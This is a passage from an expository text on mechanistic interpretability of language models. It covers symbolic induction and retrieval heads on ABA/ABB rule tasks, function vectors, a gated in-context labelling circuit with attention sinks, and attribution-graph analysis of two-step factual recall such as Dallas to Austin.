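The name circuit finds the word to copy by excluding a repeated name. A model can also copy according to a rule that it has to infer from examples, and Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, divided this behaviour into three stages. Their task uses patterns of three arbitrary tokens. Under the rule ABA the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. A prompt contains a few complete patterns and then one without its last token:

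```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The examples follow ABA, so the answer is "ks". Because the tokens are random, the model can't rely on which ones tend to occur together and has to use the pattern of repetition. Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers, gave the right answer 95% of the time after two examples.

### Three types of head

Yang and colleagues propose that the model turns tokens into variables, predicts the next variable, and turns that variable back into a token. A variable here is a signal for the role "A" or "B" that stays the same whichever token fills that role.

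Symbol abstraction heads act at the third token of each complete pattern. At the second "ptest", they attend to the first "ptest" because the tokens match. They copy its position in the pattern rather than its identity, which marks the third token as an A. If the example had been "yi ^ ptest ^ ptest", they would have attended to the second position and marked the third token as a B.

Symbolic induction heads act at the final "^", where the model makes its prediction. They attend to the third token of each example and copy the variable there. Retrieval heads act at the same position in later layers. They use the predicted variable to find the token with that role in the unfinished pattern, and copy that token.

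Symbolic induction heads seem to match by position within the pattern, unlike the ordinary induction heads in the name circuit, which match by token. Yang and colleagues tested this with four-token rules such as AABA and found that the heads' queries and keys reflected position more closely than they reflected the preceding variable. The two types are also mostly different heads, since their scores correlated at only 0.11 across the model. Gao and Gao describe another variant, induction heads that match the class of a sentence.

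### Separating the stages with two contrasts

Patching between two prompts that differ in both the rule and the answer can affect all three stages. Yang and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts that differ in only the rule or only the answer.

The first contrast varies the rule and fixes the answer token. It pairs the prompt above with this one:

```
ilege ^ iac ^ iac
yi ^ ptest ^ ptest
ixe ^ ks ^
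```

The rule is now ABB, but the answer is still "ks". Retrieval heads should write "ks" in both runs, so patching them should change nothing. Heads that carry the variable should have different states in the two runs. Inserting their ABB state into the ABA prompt should make the model retrieve B, which is "ixe" in that prompt. Neither unpatched prompt produces "ixe", so a patch that produces it cannot have just copied the other prompt's answer.

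The second contrast holds the rule constant and varies the answer token. It keeps the two ABA examples and swaps the tokens of the unfinished pattern to "ixe ^ ks ^", which makes the answer "ixe". The variable is A in both runs, so patching should change the output only at heads that carry the token itself.

The first contrast picks out two stages, and the position of the patch separates them.

| Stage | Rule | Answer token | Patched position | Layers |
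|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | varies | fixed | third token of each example | early |
| Symbolic induction | varies | fixed | final "^" | middle |
| Retrieval | fixed | varies | final "^" | late |

Each head's score is the shift in the logit difference towards the answer expected after patching. For example, if "ks" leads "ixe" by 3 before the patch and trails it by 1 afterwards, the score is 4.

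In Llama-3.1 70B, the effects appeared at the predicted positions and in the predicted order of layers, and the three sets of heads were largely separate. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one type quickly drove the probability of the correct answer towards zero. Ablating random heads, or the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, had this effect only after almost all the heads in the model were ablated.

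A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could also identify the variable from the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads, with over 98% accuracy on tokens it had not seen in training. However, the outputs also kept some information about the particular tokens, so Yang and colleagues leave open whether the model carries out a symbolic procedure or approximates one.

Every Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 model tested had the same three stages. The GPT-2 models did poorly on the task and had few or no abstraction heads. The stages also appeared in Llama-3.1 70B on verbal analogies, but with less overlap between the heads involved. Induction scores for synonyms and antonyms correlated at −0.63, so heads important for one relation tended to matter little for the other.

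Induction and retrieval may not be the only way to apply a rule. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained 12-layer transformers from scratch on a one-example version of the task. The models developed symbol abstraction heads but no heads for induction or retrieval. Instead, the final position held the two candidate tokens in separate sets of directions. Later layers rotated these directions according to the rule, so that the correct token ended up where the output layer reads it. Inferring the rule and applying it were still separate steps.

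### From one example to ten

Yang and colleagues mostly studied models that already did the task well. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) followed the circuit in Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B as the number of examples grew. On ABA, Gemma's accuracy rose from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. New heads might have joined the circuit as examples were added, or a whole stage might have become active at some point.

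In Gemma, the main change was that the same heads had larger effects. The score of head 14.0, the leading induction head, rose about eightfold on ABB, from 0.9 to 7.4, and that of head 18.6, the leading retrieval head, rose more than fivefold. Wessel ranked the heads at one, two, four and ten examples. In Gemma, three abstraction heads, four induction heads and three retrieval heads stayed in the top five throughout, whereas two random sets of five would share 0.12 heads on average. Llama's results were similar.

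Qwen fits the pattern less well. Only one abstraction head and one induction head stayed in its top five, although more stayed in the top ten. That induction head's score rose from 2.20 with one example to 3.51 with two, then fell to 1.67 with ten. The leading heads' scores therefore do not always grow with more examples, and Wessel notes that in Qwen the effect seems to spread over more heads as examples are added.

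These scores come only from prompts the model answered correctly, and Gemma answers only a minority of one-example prompts correctly. To test whether the circuit also works on prompts the model gets wrong, Wessel copied head outputs from a ten-example run into a one-example run with the same rule and unfinished pattern. In Gemma on ABA, patching all three stages raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Patching only the induction heads gave 71%, only the retrieval heads 67%, and only the abstraction heads 20%. Patching random heads outside the circuit gave 9%.

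Wessel takes the shortfall when patching retrieval heads alone as evidence that the rescue depends on earlier stages. This evidence is fairly weak because the retrieval heads' outputs from the ten-example run already contain the answer. The shortfall could also arise if the patch left out some heads that help retrieve the answer.

Prompts with no examples give a clearer result, because "ks ^ ixe ^" alone contains no rule. Patching seven induction heads and nine retrieval heads from a ten-example run, out of Gemma's 208 heads, raised accuracy from 1% to 56% on ABA and from 8% to 73% on ABB. Patching the retrieval heads alone reached only 18% on ABA. The same prompt produced "ks" or "ixe" depending on the rule in the ten-example run. The later stages can therefore apply a rule that is not in the prompt, which supports Wessel's view that examples strengthen a circuit already in the weights.

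### Replacing the induction stage with a vector

A function vector is a single vector that can make a model perform a task without examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) built such vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
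2. Insert each average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measure how much it raises the probability of the right answer.
3. Take the set S of heads with the largest effects over many tasks, and add up their averages for task t: v_t = Σ ā_h,t, summed over the heads h in S.

In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, S contained ten heads. On prompts with no examples, adding v_t to the residual stream at layer 9 raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding it in late layers had far less effect, which suggests that later layers have to act on the vector and that it doesn't contain the answer itself.

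Yang and colleagues found that the heads producing function vectors are nearly the same as the symbolic induction heads (correlation 0.86). If so, a function vector should be able to replace the output of the induction stage. Wessel tested this in Gemma by making one vector per rule from ten-example prompts and adding it at layer 12 to prompts with no examples. In some runs, Wessel also zeroed the outputs of the seven induction heads or the nine retrieval heads at the final position.

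| Condition | ABA accuracy | ABB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, induction heads ablated | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads ablated | 13% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

On ABA, the vector added 85 percentage points. Ablating the retrieval heads removed 73 of those points, while ablating the induction heads removed 21. This is expected if induction comes before retrieval. Once the vector supplies the predicted variable, the model can largely do without the heads that normally compute it, but it still needs the heads that use it to find a token. If retrieval came before induction, replacing the induction stage's output with the vector would have made both groups dispensable.

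Part of this asymmetry follows from the task, since some component has to fetch the token regardless of what supplies the rule. The experiment also had no control in which random heads were ablated, so some of the drop could be general damage from zeroing nine heads.

On ABB, the vector completely replaced the induction stage. It did not on ABA, perhaps because the induction heads, most of which come after the point where Wessel added the vector, also read and strengthen it. On ABB, accuracy without the retrieval heads stayed well above the 11% baseline, so some of the vector's effect must reach the output by another route.

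The vector is also only a rough approximation of what the induction heads write. Wessel summed the outputs of 29 heads, more than the induction and retrieval heads combined, and multiplied the sum by 25. Without the scaling, accuracy on ABA was only 2%. The test shows that a strong signal in this direction can replace the induction stage, but the stage may normally use a different or weaker signal.

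### Do the induction heads pass on only a variable?

If the induction heads send a pure variable to the retrieval heads, their outputs should work equally well in a prompt with different tokens. Wessel patched the induction heads from ten-example runs that had the same rule as the one-example prompt but shared no tokens with it. These are the results for ABA:

| Model | No patch | Same tokens | Different tokens |
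|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 60% | 83% | 83% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 17% | 71% | 54% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27% | 83% | 56% |

The Llama results match the prediction. In Gemma, about a third of the effect depended on shared tokens, and in Qwen about half did. The induction heads in those two models therefore seem to pass on some information about the particular tokens along with the rule, which makes induction and retrieval harder to separate. The substitution test used Gemma, one of these two models.

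The signal may also depend on how the prompt presents the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for the same concept from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts and found them nearly orthogonal. Todd and colleagues had found that a vector from one prompt template often works in others. The two results are compatible, because a model could respond to a vector in many formats but produce a different one in each. Wessel's tests with new tokens kept the format the same, so they can't show whether the variable is abstract across formats.

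### Beyond copying, and heads that both rules share

The answer to an ABA or ABB problem is always in the prompt, so the last stage only has to copy it. In letter-string analogies, the model also has to change a letter. For example, if "i j k" becomes "i j l", it has to change the last letter of a new string in the same way. Yang and colleagues found the three stages here too, but in Llama-3.1 70B the MLPs had most of their effect after the retrieval heads. They suggest that the model first retrieves the old letter and that later MLPs change it to the next one, which would add a fourth step. In Gemma, Wessel found that heads 14.0 and 18.6 again led the induction and retrieval stages, but the leading abstraction heads were different.

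In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a task less like copying, in which Llama-3.1 70B names the thing a description refers to. Attention heads up to about layer 40 combined information from the examples into a shared set of directions, and later layers used those directions to produce the word. Removing the directions lowered performance but didn't eliminate it, so the model must have other ways to reach the answer. These results support the general idea that the model builds a representation and then uses it, but they don't test the division into abstraction, induction and retrieval.

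Patching reveals only what differs between paired prompts, so the two contrasts also miss any head that does the same thing under both rules and for any tokens, such as one that detects where each pattern begins. Wessel suggests that these missed heads explain why patching all three stages in Gemma reached 88% on ABA, while the model itself reached 99% with ten examples.

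## Labelling sentences from examples: writers, readers and a gate

In the ABA task, the rule depends only on which tokens repeat. A model can also infer a rule about meaning, such as which of two made-up labels goes with sentences about food. Gao and Gao traced this behaviour through Qwen3-4B-Base and then looked for the same circuit in SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. A short prompt in their format looks like this:

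```
The bread came out of the oven golden -> foo
A dull and overlong film -> bar
The best novel of the year -> bar
She stirred the onions into the sauce -> foo
The rice needs ten more minutes ->
```

The answer is "foo", because "foo" follows sentences about food and "bar" follows reviews. Most of the experiments use six or twelve examples instead of four.

The score is the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. It is measured in nats, and a margin of x nats means the correct label is e^x times as probable as the other. If the correct label is "foo" and the model gives it a probability of 0.60 and "bar" 0.08, the margin is ln(0.60/0.08), or about 2 nats.

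### One prompt through the circuit

In Qwen, the circuit has seven groups of components. The first two act at the label tokens and the rest at the final arrow, where the model predicts the answer.

1. Sixteen duplicate-token heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from the second "bar" to the first, and from the second "foo" to the first. They mark these labels as repeated.
2. About twenty writer heads in layers 10 to 23 attend from each label back to its sentence and write the sentence's class at the label token.
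3. Pooling heads in layers 20 to 23 collect the repetition marks into a single signal at the final arrow. This signal is the gate, and its activity opens the read.
4. Two query heads, 22.10 and 23.26, write the class of the new sentence.
5. About ninety reader heads, from layer 21 upwards, compare that class with the class stored at each label. They attend most to the labels that match and copy them.
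6. Twenty-four brake heads in layers 22 to 34 lower the score of the most recent label, which is "foo" in this prompt.
7. Copier heads in layers 30 to 35 and the last MLPs turn what the readers collected into logits.

An earlier paper, *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, described three operations: encoding each text, merging it with its label token, and retrieving the labels of similar examples. Gao and Gao add a gate, a group of opposing heads, and a description of what the label token stores. Some induction heads that Luger and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku accept related content in place of an identical token, as the readers do.

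### What each label token stores

If a label token's key holds the class of its sentence and its value holds the label's identity, swapping the labels should change the output through the values, which determine what a head copies. Changing a sentence should change the output through the keys, which affect where the head attends.

In the first experiment, Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt without changing the sentences. This switched the correct label and changed the margin by −7.18 nats. Patching the keys and values of the label tokens at every layer reproduced this change exactly. The match would be exact in any transformer, even an untrained one, because the two prompts differ only at the label tokens, and information from those tokens reaches other positions only through their keys and values.

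Narrower patches are more informative. The values in layers 21 to 29 alone accounted for 86% of the change. For the eight readers with the sharpest attention, patching the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while patching the keys raised it by 0.56, which is the wrong direction. Heads in Qwen share keys and values in groups of four, and three of the 72 groups in these nine layers accounted for about half of the effect.

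The second experiment kept the labels and replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, so that "foo" might follow a review. On six-example prompts, this changed the margin by −2.87 nats. Gao and Gao attribute −2.35 of this to the label tokens' keys in layers 21 to 29, although their full list of effects gives the same figure for keys and values together. The comparison is cleaner for the eight sharpest readers, whose keys carried −0.55 and whose values carried +0.10. The effect therefore moves from values to keys when the experiment changes sentences instead of labels.

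Any patch between prompts can also carry over general context, but patches from Gao and Gao's same-class control prompts moved the margin by at most 0.06 nats. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows why this control matters. In a Qwen model that adds and subtracts clock times, restoring one head's activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablation. Patching the head from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt then raised the score of the addition answer by 1.21 nats, which suggested that the head carried the operation. But a patch from another subtraction prompt raised that score by 1.34 nats, so the head was carrying something more general than the operation.

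The writers are harder to identify than what they write. No single writer accounts for more than 5% of the effect, and ablating six of the leading writers had no more effect than ablating six random heads from the same layers. Their contributions also seem to build up over several layers. In SmolLM3, adding the class direction to the label tokens at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while spreading the same total over four layers raised it by 0.56. Doubling the total reduced the single-layer gain to 0.20 and increased the four-layer gain to 0.69.

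Some classes never become usable keys. For example, the model could not learn to label words by whether they had an odd or even number of letters, and Gao and Gao found no linear representation of that property at the final arrow. When they added a class direction by hand at both the labels and the new item, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Adding it at only one of the two made almost no difference, as one would expect if the readers depend on a match between them.

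### Attention with nothing to read

Because softmax weights add up to one, a head can't attend to nothing. Many heads instead attend to an attention sink, a position that contributes little and is usually the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. The first token's value vector is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

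The share of attention on the sink therefore works as a volume control. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write a head's output as

output = (1 − a_sink) × (weighted average of the other positions' values),

where a_sink is the attention on the sink and the sink's own value is close to zero. A head with 90% of its attention on the sink writes at a tenth of full strength.

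*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require an attention sink. In one such task, the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this accurately must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees a sink only in some layer and at some position. A model whose attention weights need not add up to one can do the task without a sink. Consistent with this, the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that in language models, a modified softmax whose weights can sum to less than one cut attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

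In Qwen, the gate controls how much attention the readers give to the sink. Gao and Gao compared prompts where both labels appear twice with prompts where all four labels are different (the last two might be "vex" and "baz"). At the final arrow in layer 23, one direction in the residual stream perfectly separated the two kinds of prompt in held-out pairs, with average projections of about +18 and −21. With four different labels, reader 29.11 put 91% of its attention on the first token.

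Gao and Gao added the gate direction to a prompt without repeats, at the strength the model uses. In three strong readers, this lowered the sink's attention score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels, while a random direction of the same length changed it by at most 0.2. The score of matching labels relative to non-matching ones rose by less than 0.5. The gate therefore mainly controls how strongly the readers read, and has a much smaller effect on which labels they read.

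The evidence is weaker for the steps on either side of the gate. Ablating the sixteen duplicate-token heads lowered the gate signal on prompts with repeats from +18.3 to −0.3, about half the distance to its value on prompts without repeats. Ablating sixteen random heads changed it by at most 0.7. Gao and Gao don't know where the other half of the difference comes from.

To test the step after the gate, they ablated the duplicate-token heads on prompts without repeats and added the gate direction by hand, which raised the margin by 0.58 nats. When they removed the direction from the queries of twenty readers, the margin still rose by 0.43 nats. At double strength, it rose by 0.90 nats without the removal and 0.61 with it. Only a quarter to a third of the gate's effect on the answer therefore passes through the route in their circuit diagram. They looked for the rest in other heads' queries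 and in the MLPs but didn't find a second specific route.

The sink also has a little content. Qwen adds no start marker, so the sink is the first word of the prompt. Setting its value to zero in the layers with most of the readers raised the loss by 0.33 nats on prompts without repeats and by almost nothing on prompts with them. Replacing it with the value from another prompt raised the loss by 1.50 nats. Later layers therefore depend on some content in the readers' default output.

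### A formula for the readout

Because a reader uses a softmax, one can write down how much of its attention should go to the matching labels. Suppose that n of N example labels match, and that each has an attention score L. Set the score of non-matching labels to 0, let S be the sink's score, and let r be the combined weight of all other tokens. The attention on matching labels is then

m = n e^L / (n e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S).

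A made-up head might have e^L = 8, r = 4 and e^S = 20. With twelve examples, six of them matching, m = 48 / (48 + 6 + 4 + 20), or about 0.62. If the gate closes and the sink's score rises by 3 nats, e^S grows about twentyfold, to about 400, and m falls to 0.10.

The formula is just the definition of softmax, so the claim to test is that each head's L, r and S stay the same when the prompt changes. Gao and Gao fitted them on twelve-example prompts with two to six classes. The data determine only the sum r + e^S, so each head has two constants, L and this sum. The formula came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. The same constants predicted attention in prompts with only one example per class, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

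The predictions failed on prompts with eighteen examples. Gao and Gao had defined success as a median error below 0.07, but the errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and nearly all the predictions were too high. The formula implies that extra matching labels take attention away from the sink. For the made-up head, going from six matches in twelve to nine in eighteen would raise m to 0.69 and lower the sink's share from 26% to 19%. But the sharpest readers in Qwen kept 34% to 36% of their attention on the sink at both lengths. Head 29.11 gave 0.18 of its attention to six matching labels and 0.19 to nine, so the extra labels mostly divided the same total. The scores themselves must therefore shift as the prompt gets longer, and Gao and Gao have no explanation for this.

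### Stages made of many weak heads

Ablating twenty readers together lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers changed it by +0.02. Ablating any single reader lowered it by at most 0.09. Gao and Gao chose the twenty readers on one sample of prompts and tested them on another, so the result isn't an effect of picking heads that happened to score well. This is good evidence that the readers form a stage in which no single head is indispensable.

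They explain the large number of heads by how little each one can write. No head in Qwen writes more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads (1.3 / 0.2 = 6.5). A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts needs at least four, because a head can contribute 0.4 nats by going from +0.2 to −0.2. The second case is closer to what they measured, since the average margin in their breakdown of the answer was 0.68 nats and the change was −1.33 nats when the new sentence switched class. It took fourteen heads to account for half of that change and 46 to account for 80%.

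This argument applies only to heads that write the answer directly. Attention in layers 21 to 29, where most of the readers are, wrote 0.14 of the 0.68 nats, while attention in layers 30 to 35 wrote 0.66 and the late MLPs subtracted 0.11. The limit on direct output therefore explains the large number of final writers better than it explains the ninety readers.

Another experiment also suggests that limited output is only part of the reason. Gao and Gao ablated seventeen of the twenty readers, which raised the loss by 0.89 nats when the labels were rare made-up words. Multiplying the output of the other three by four reduced this increase only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made things worse. If the readers were interchangeable and merely weak, strengthening three of them should have made up for losing the rest, so the missing heads must have supplied information that these three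 lack. A prediction based on the output limit also had only weak support. Removing the seven strongest direct writers among the copiers should have raised the loss by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the increase was 0.16, with an interval that included zero.

The brakes are also a group of weak heads and resemble the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Ablating all 24 raised the margin by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for random heads. They seem to correct for the order of the examples. The readers attend more to later labels, and without the brakes the model favors whichever label came last. The correction is incomplete, since reordering the examples still changes the margin by more than one nat on half of the prompts.

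Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, because a preference for recent labels does more harm in those prompts. After 400 training steps, ablating the brakes had about the same effect (+1.32 nats) as it did after training on prompts with few examples (+1.44 nats). In both cases, the model had become about three times as dependent on its readers.

Testing heads one at a time can easily miss such a group, as results on Llama show. Gao and Gao ablated each of the 288 heads in layers 16 to 27 individually, and none changed the margin by more than 0.12 nats. But ablating the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats on new prompts, compared with 0.12 for random heads.

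Other stages in Qwen are much more concentrated. The two query heads carry 40% of the effect of switching the new sentence's class. Their output barely resembles the class direction stored at the labels (cosine 0.07), but 64% of it lies in the directions that the readers' queries use for matching, compared with 4% for random directions. This overlap supports the boundary between the query heads and the readers.

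### How much passes through the readers

To measure the readers' share, Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of twenty readers at the final arrow with their outputs from a prompt in which a sentence had switched class. With rare words as labels, this patch produced −1.08 of the total change of −1.80 nats. With labels such as "foo" and "bar", it produced −0.54 of −0.95. These twenty heads therefore carry about sixty percent of the change. In the other two models, Gao and Gao patched sixteen random heads as a control, which had very little effect.

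The patch covered only twenty of about ninety readers, and the others probably account for some of the remaining forty percent, so that remainder is not necessarily evidence of a second mechanism. But the experiment cannot rule out routes that avoid the readers.

Gao and Gao then repeated the patch while holding the inputs to later components fixed. Between a quarter and a third of the readers' effect passed through the attention heads in layers 30 to 35, somewhat more passed through the MLPs in those layers, and the remaining third bypassed both. The boundary between readers and copiers is real, but a diagram with a single arrow from readers to copiers would leave out most of the readers' effect.

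In a further test, Gao and Gao kept only the circuit's heads at the final arrow and replaced the outputs of all other heads there with their outputs on another prompt. With the circuit's 79 heads, the margin fell from 1.14 to 0.67 nats for rare-word labels and from 0.55 to 0.27 for symbols. With a random set of about the same size, the margins were 0.16 and −0.10 nats. Gao and Gao later added 110 heads found using real words as labels. The resulting 189 heads, out of 1,152, gave margins 1.26 and 0.89 nats higher than those of the intact model.

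These heads are clearly sufficient to retrieve the label, but a circuit that outperforms the model by this much isn't a faithful copy of it. On balance, the omitted heads further reduce performance. The test also left every earlier token position intact, so it supports the account of how the model reads the stored classes, but not of how it stores them.

### Other models and a model trained from scratch

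Gao and Gao counted a link as replicated if the same intervention had an effect in the same direction, with an interval that excluded zero, and the control showed no effect, even if the effect size differed. By this standard, all three models store label identity in the values and have groups of readers and opposing heads. Twenty readers carried the whole effect of a class switch in SmolLM3 and about half of it in Llama. In Llama, the readers' effect reached the output without passing through the late layers.

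The gate varies more between models. Llama gave a label on 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% for Qwen. Adding the gate direction raised the margin in all three models. On prompts with repeats, ablating the duplicate-token heads should lower the margin if the circuit is right, but in SmolLM3 it raised the margin by 0.90 nats. These heads have therefore been shown to influence the answer through the gate only in Qwen. In Llama, the heads that score highest as induction heads act as a second kind of gate. When active, they keep the readers' attention on the sink, which blocks the read.

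To find out why a model would have a gate, Gao and Gao trained a four-layer transformer with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. It developed stored classes and readers, with only one or two readers in the last layer, so the task does not require a large group of them. In six runs, it developed no gate. Retrieving a label was always correct in its training data, whether or not labels repeated.

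They then changed the data so that the answer to a prompt without repeated labels was a random new label, which made retrieval useless on those prompts. Four of five runs learned the task, with margins of about 9 nats on prompts with repeats and 2 nats on prompts without. In the earlier runs, the two margins had been about equal.

A direction for repetition also appeared in these four runs. In the clearest case, pushing a prompt with repeats towards "no repeats" cut the margin from 9.0 to 1.1 nats, while a random push cut it to 5.8. The opposite push on a prompt without repeats raised the margin from 2.3 to 8.0, while a random push left it at 1.8. Two other runs responded clearly to only one of the two pushes, and the fourth responded clearly to neither. The results support the idea that a gate develops when reading from the prompt is sometimes a mistake. It is a plausible guess that pretrained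 models acquired their gates for the same reason, but Gao and Gao did not vary the training data of those models.

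## Two-step factual recall and the grouping of features into steps

The circuits described so far mostly select a token that already appears in the prompt. A model that completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" must get the answer from its weights, since the prompt mentions neither Austin nor Texas. It might recall first that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas, capitals and Austin. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, had already looked for the two-step process with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether a model internally identifies the unnamed singer, Stevie Wonder, and whether it then uses stored information about him.

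In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used an attribution graph to trace the Dallas prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku. Other researchers have since repeated the analysis in open models using different units, so comparing the results can show whether the steps of a circuit depend on how researchers divide up the model.

### From Dallas to Austin

The nodes of the graph are features from a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Lindsey and colleagues merged related features by hand into supernodes, and the simplified graph has three main steps:

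1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities in general.
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit for "Austin".

The first two steps run in parallel, and the third combines their results. The graph also contains a shortcut that connects the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features without passing through the Texas features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model recalls the two facts in turn and also uses the shortcut.

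To check the graph against the model, the researchers inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. The two branches therefore seem to be largely independent.

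Some of this agreement is automatic. The method applies each change up to a chosen layer and blocks its indirect effects before that layer, so the features in those layers must respond as the graph's direct connections predict. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which the method does not fix in advance.

### Replacing Texas with California

If the answer depends on the Texas features, replacing them with features for another state should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues found a set of California features by running the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

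Inserting the California features provides stronger evidence than inhibition because it leads to a specific new answer. General damage to a circuit could change the answer, but it is unlikely to produce the capital of the inserted state. Since the prompt still mentioned Dallas, the model must have used the California features to get Sacramento. Later layers can therefore use the state these features represent to determine the matching capital.

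The swap doesn't show how much of the normal answer comes through the Texas features. The Dallas features were still active, so the shortcut presumably still favoured "Austin", and the injected signal was strong enough to override it. Measuring the shortcut's share would require changing the Dallas features while holding the Texas features fixed.

Swaps to places other than US states needed stronger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for these places fit less naturally into the circuit. If so, the last step is partly specialised for states. They present the Dallas prompt as a success case, and say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The example shows that a model can recall facts in steps, but gives little evidence of how often models do so.

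### How people group features

Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph that is too large to read. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, obtained 1,182 features for the Dallas prompt in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. To simplify such a graph, people look at the texts that activate each feature and the tokens it promotes, then merge features that seem to do the same job on that prompt. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, estimate that this takes one to two hours per graph, but the blog post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes several days of annotating the Dallas graph by hand.

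The result depends on which features the researcher judges important enough to include and how broad each group is. For example, the researcher could add features for neighbouring states to the Texas group, group them separately or leave them out. Many features also respond to several unrelated things, and the researcher includes them based on the one meaning that fits the prompt.

It can also be hard to tell whether a feature represents a concept or promotes a word. One feature in Birardi and Paulo's graph is most active on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it could be mistaken for a detector of that verb. On other prompts, it is most active on "is", "the" or "as" just before the word "capital", so "say capital" is a better label.

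These choices determine how much of the graph a diagram covers. A public, human-made diagram of the Dallas graph in Gemma groups 21 features into five supernodes. Birardi and Paulo calculate that only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through those features.

Lindsey and colleagues fix their labels and groups before they measure the effects of interventions. This is useful because researchers could otherwise keep moving features between groups until the results fitted their explanation.

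### Grouping by inputs and effects

Three research groups have tried to automate this work, each with a different idea of what makes two features similar. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by what drives them and what they affect. For each neuron, it uses gradients to estimate how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activity, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the leading candidate answers.

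Take two neurons, and let a be the similarity of their inputs and b the similarity of their effects, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity on that prompt is

s = 2ab / (a + b).

The combined score is high only if both a and b are high. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, it is 0.18, whereas a plain average would be 0.5. If two neurons respond to the same words but push towards opposite answers, the score is zero. An algorithm then sorts the neurons into clusters, but the researchers choose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for questions about state capitals. The clusters are not sharply separated, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct groups.

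The researchers tested the clusters' causal effects by setting their neurons to zero. On the Dallas question, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Removing a cluster labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer at 93.4%. Removing one labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", presumably the start of "Oklahoma City", to 22.1%. Removing most other clusters individually had little effect.

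These effects broadly match the diagram for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the label "Dallas Texas" suggests that the algorithm merged two groups that people had kept separate. The merge is understandable, because neurons for Dallas and neurons for Texas both depend on the word "Dallas" and both promote "Austin". The step from Dallas to Texas may therefore lie inside a single cluster, where a diagram of the clusters can't show it.

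### Grouping by descriptions

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. They have a language model, GPT-5 mini, describe each feature using a few texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. GPT-5 mini then proposes groups based on the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features to groups in batches, and merges or drops groups where necessary.

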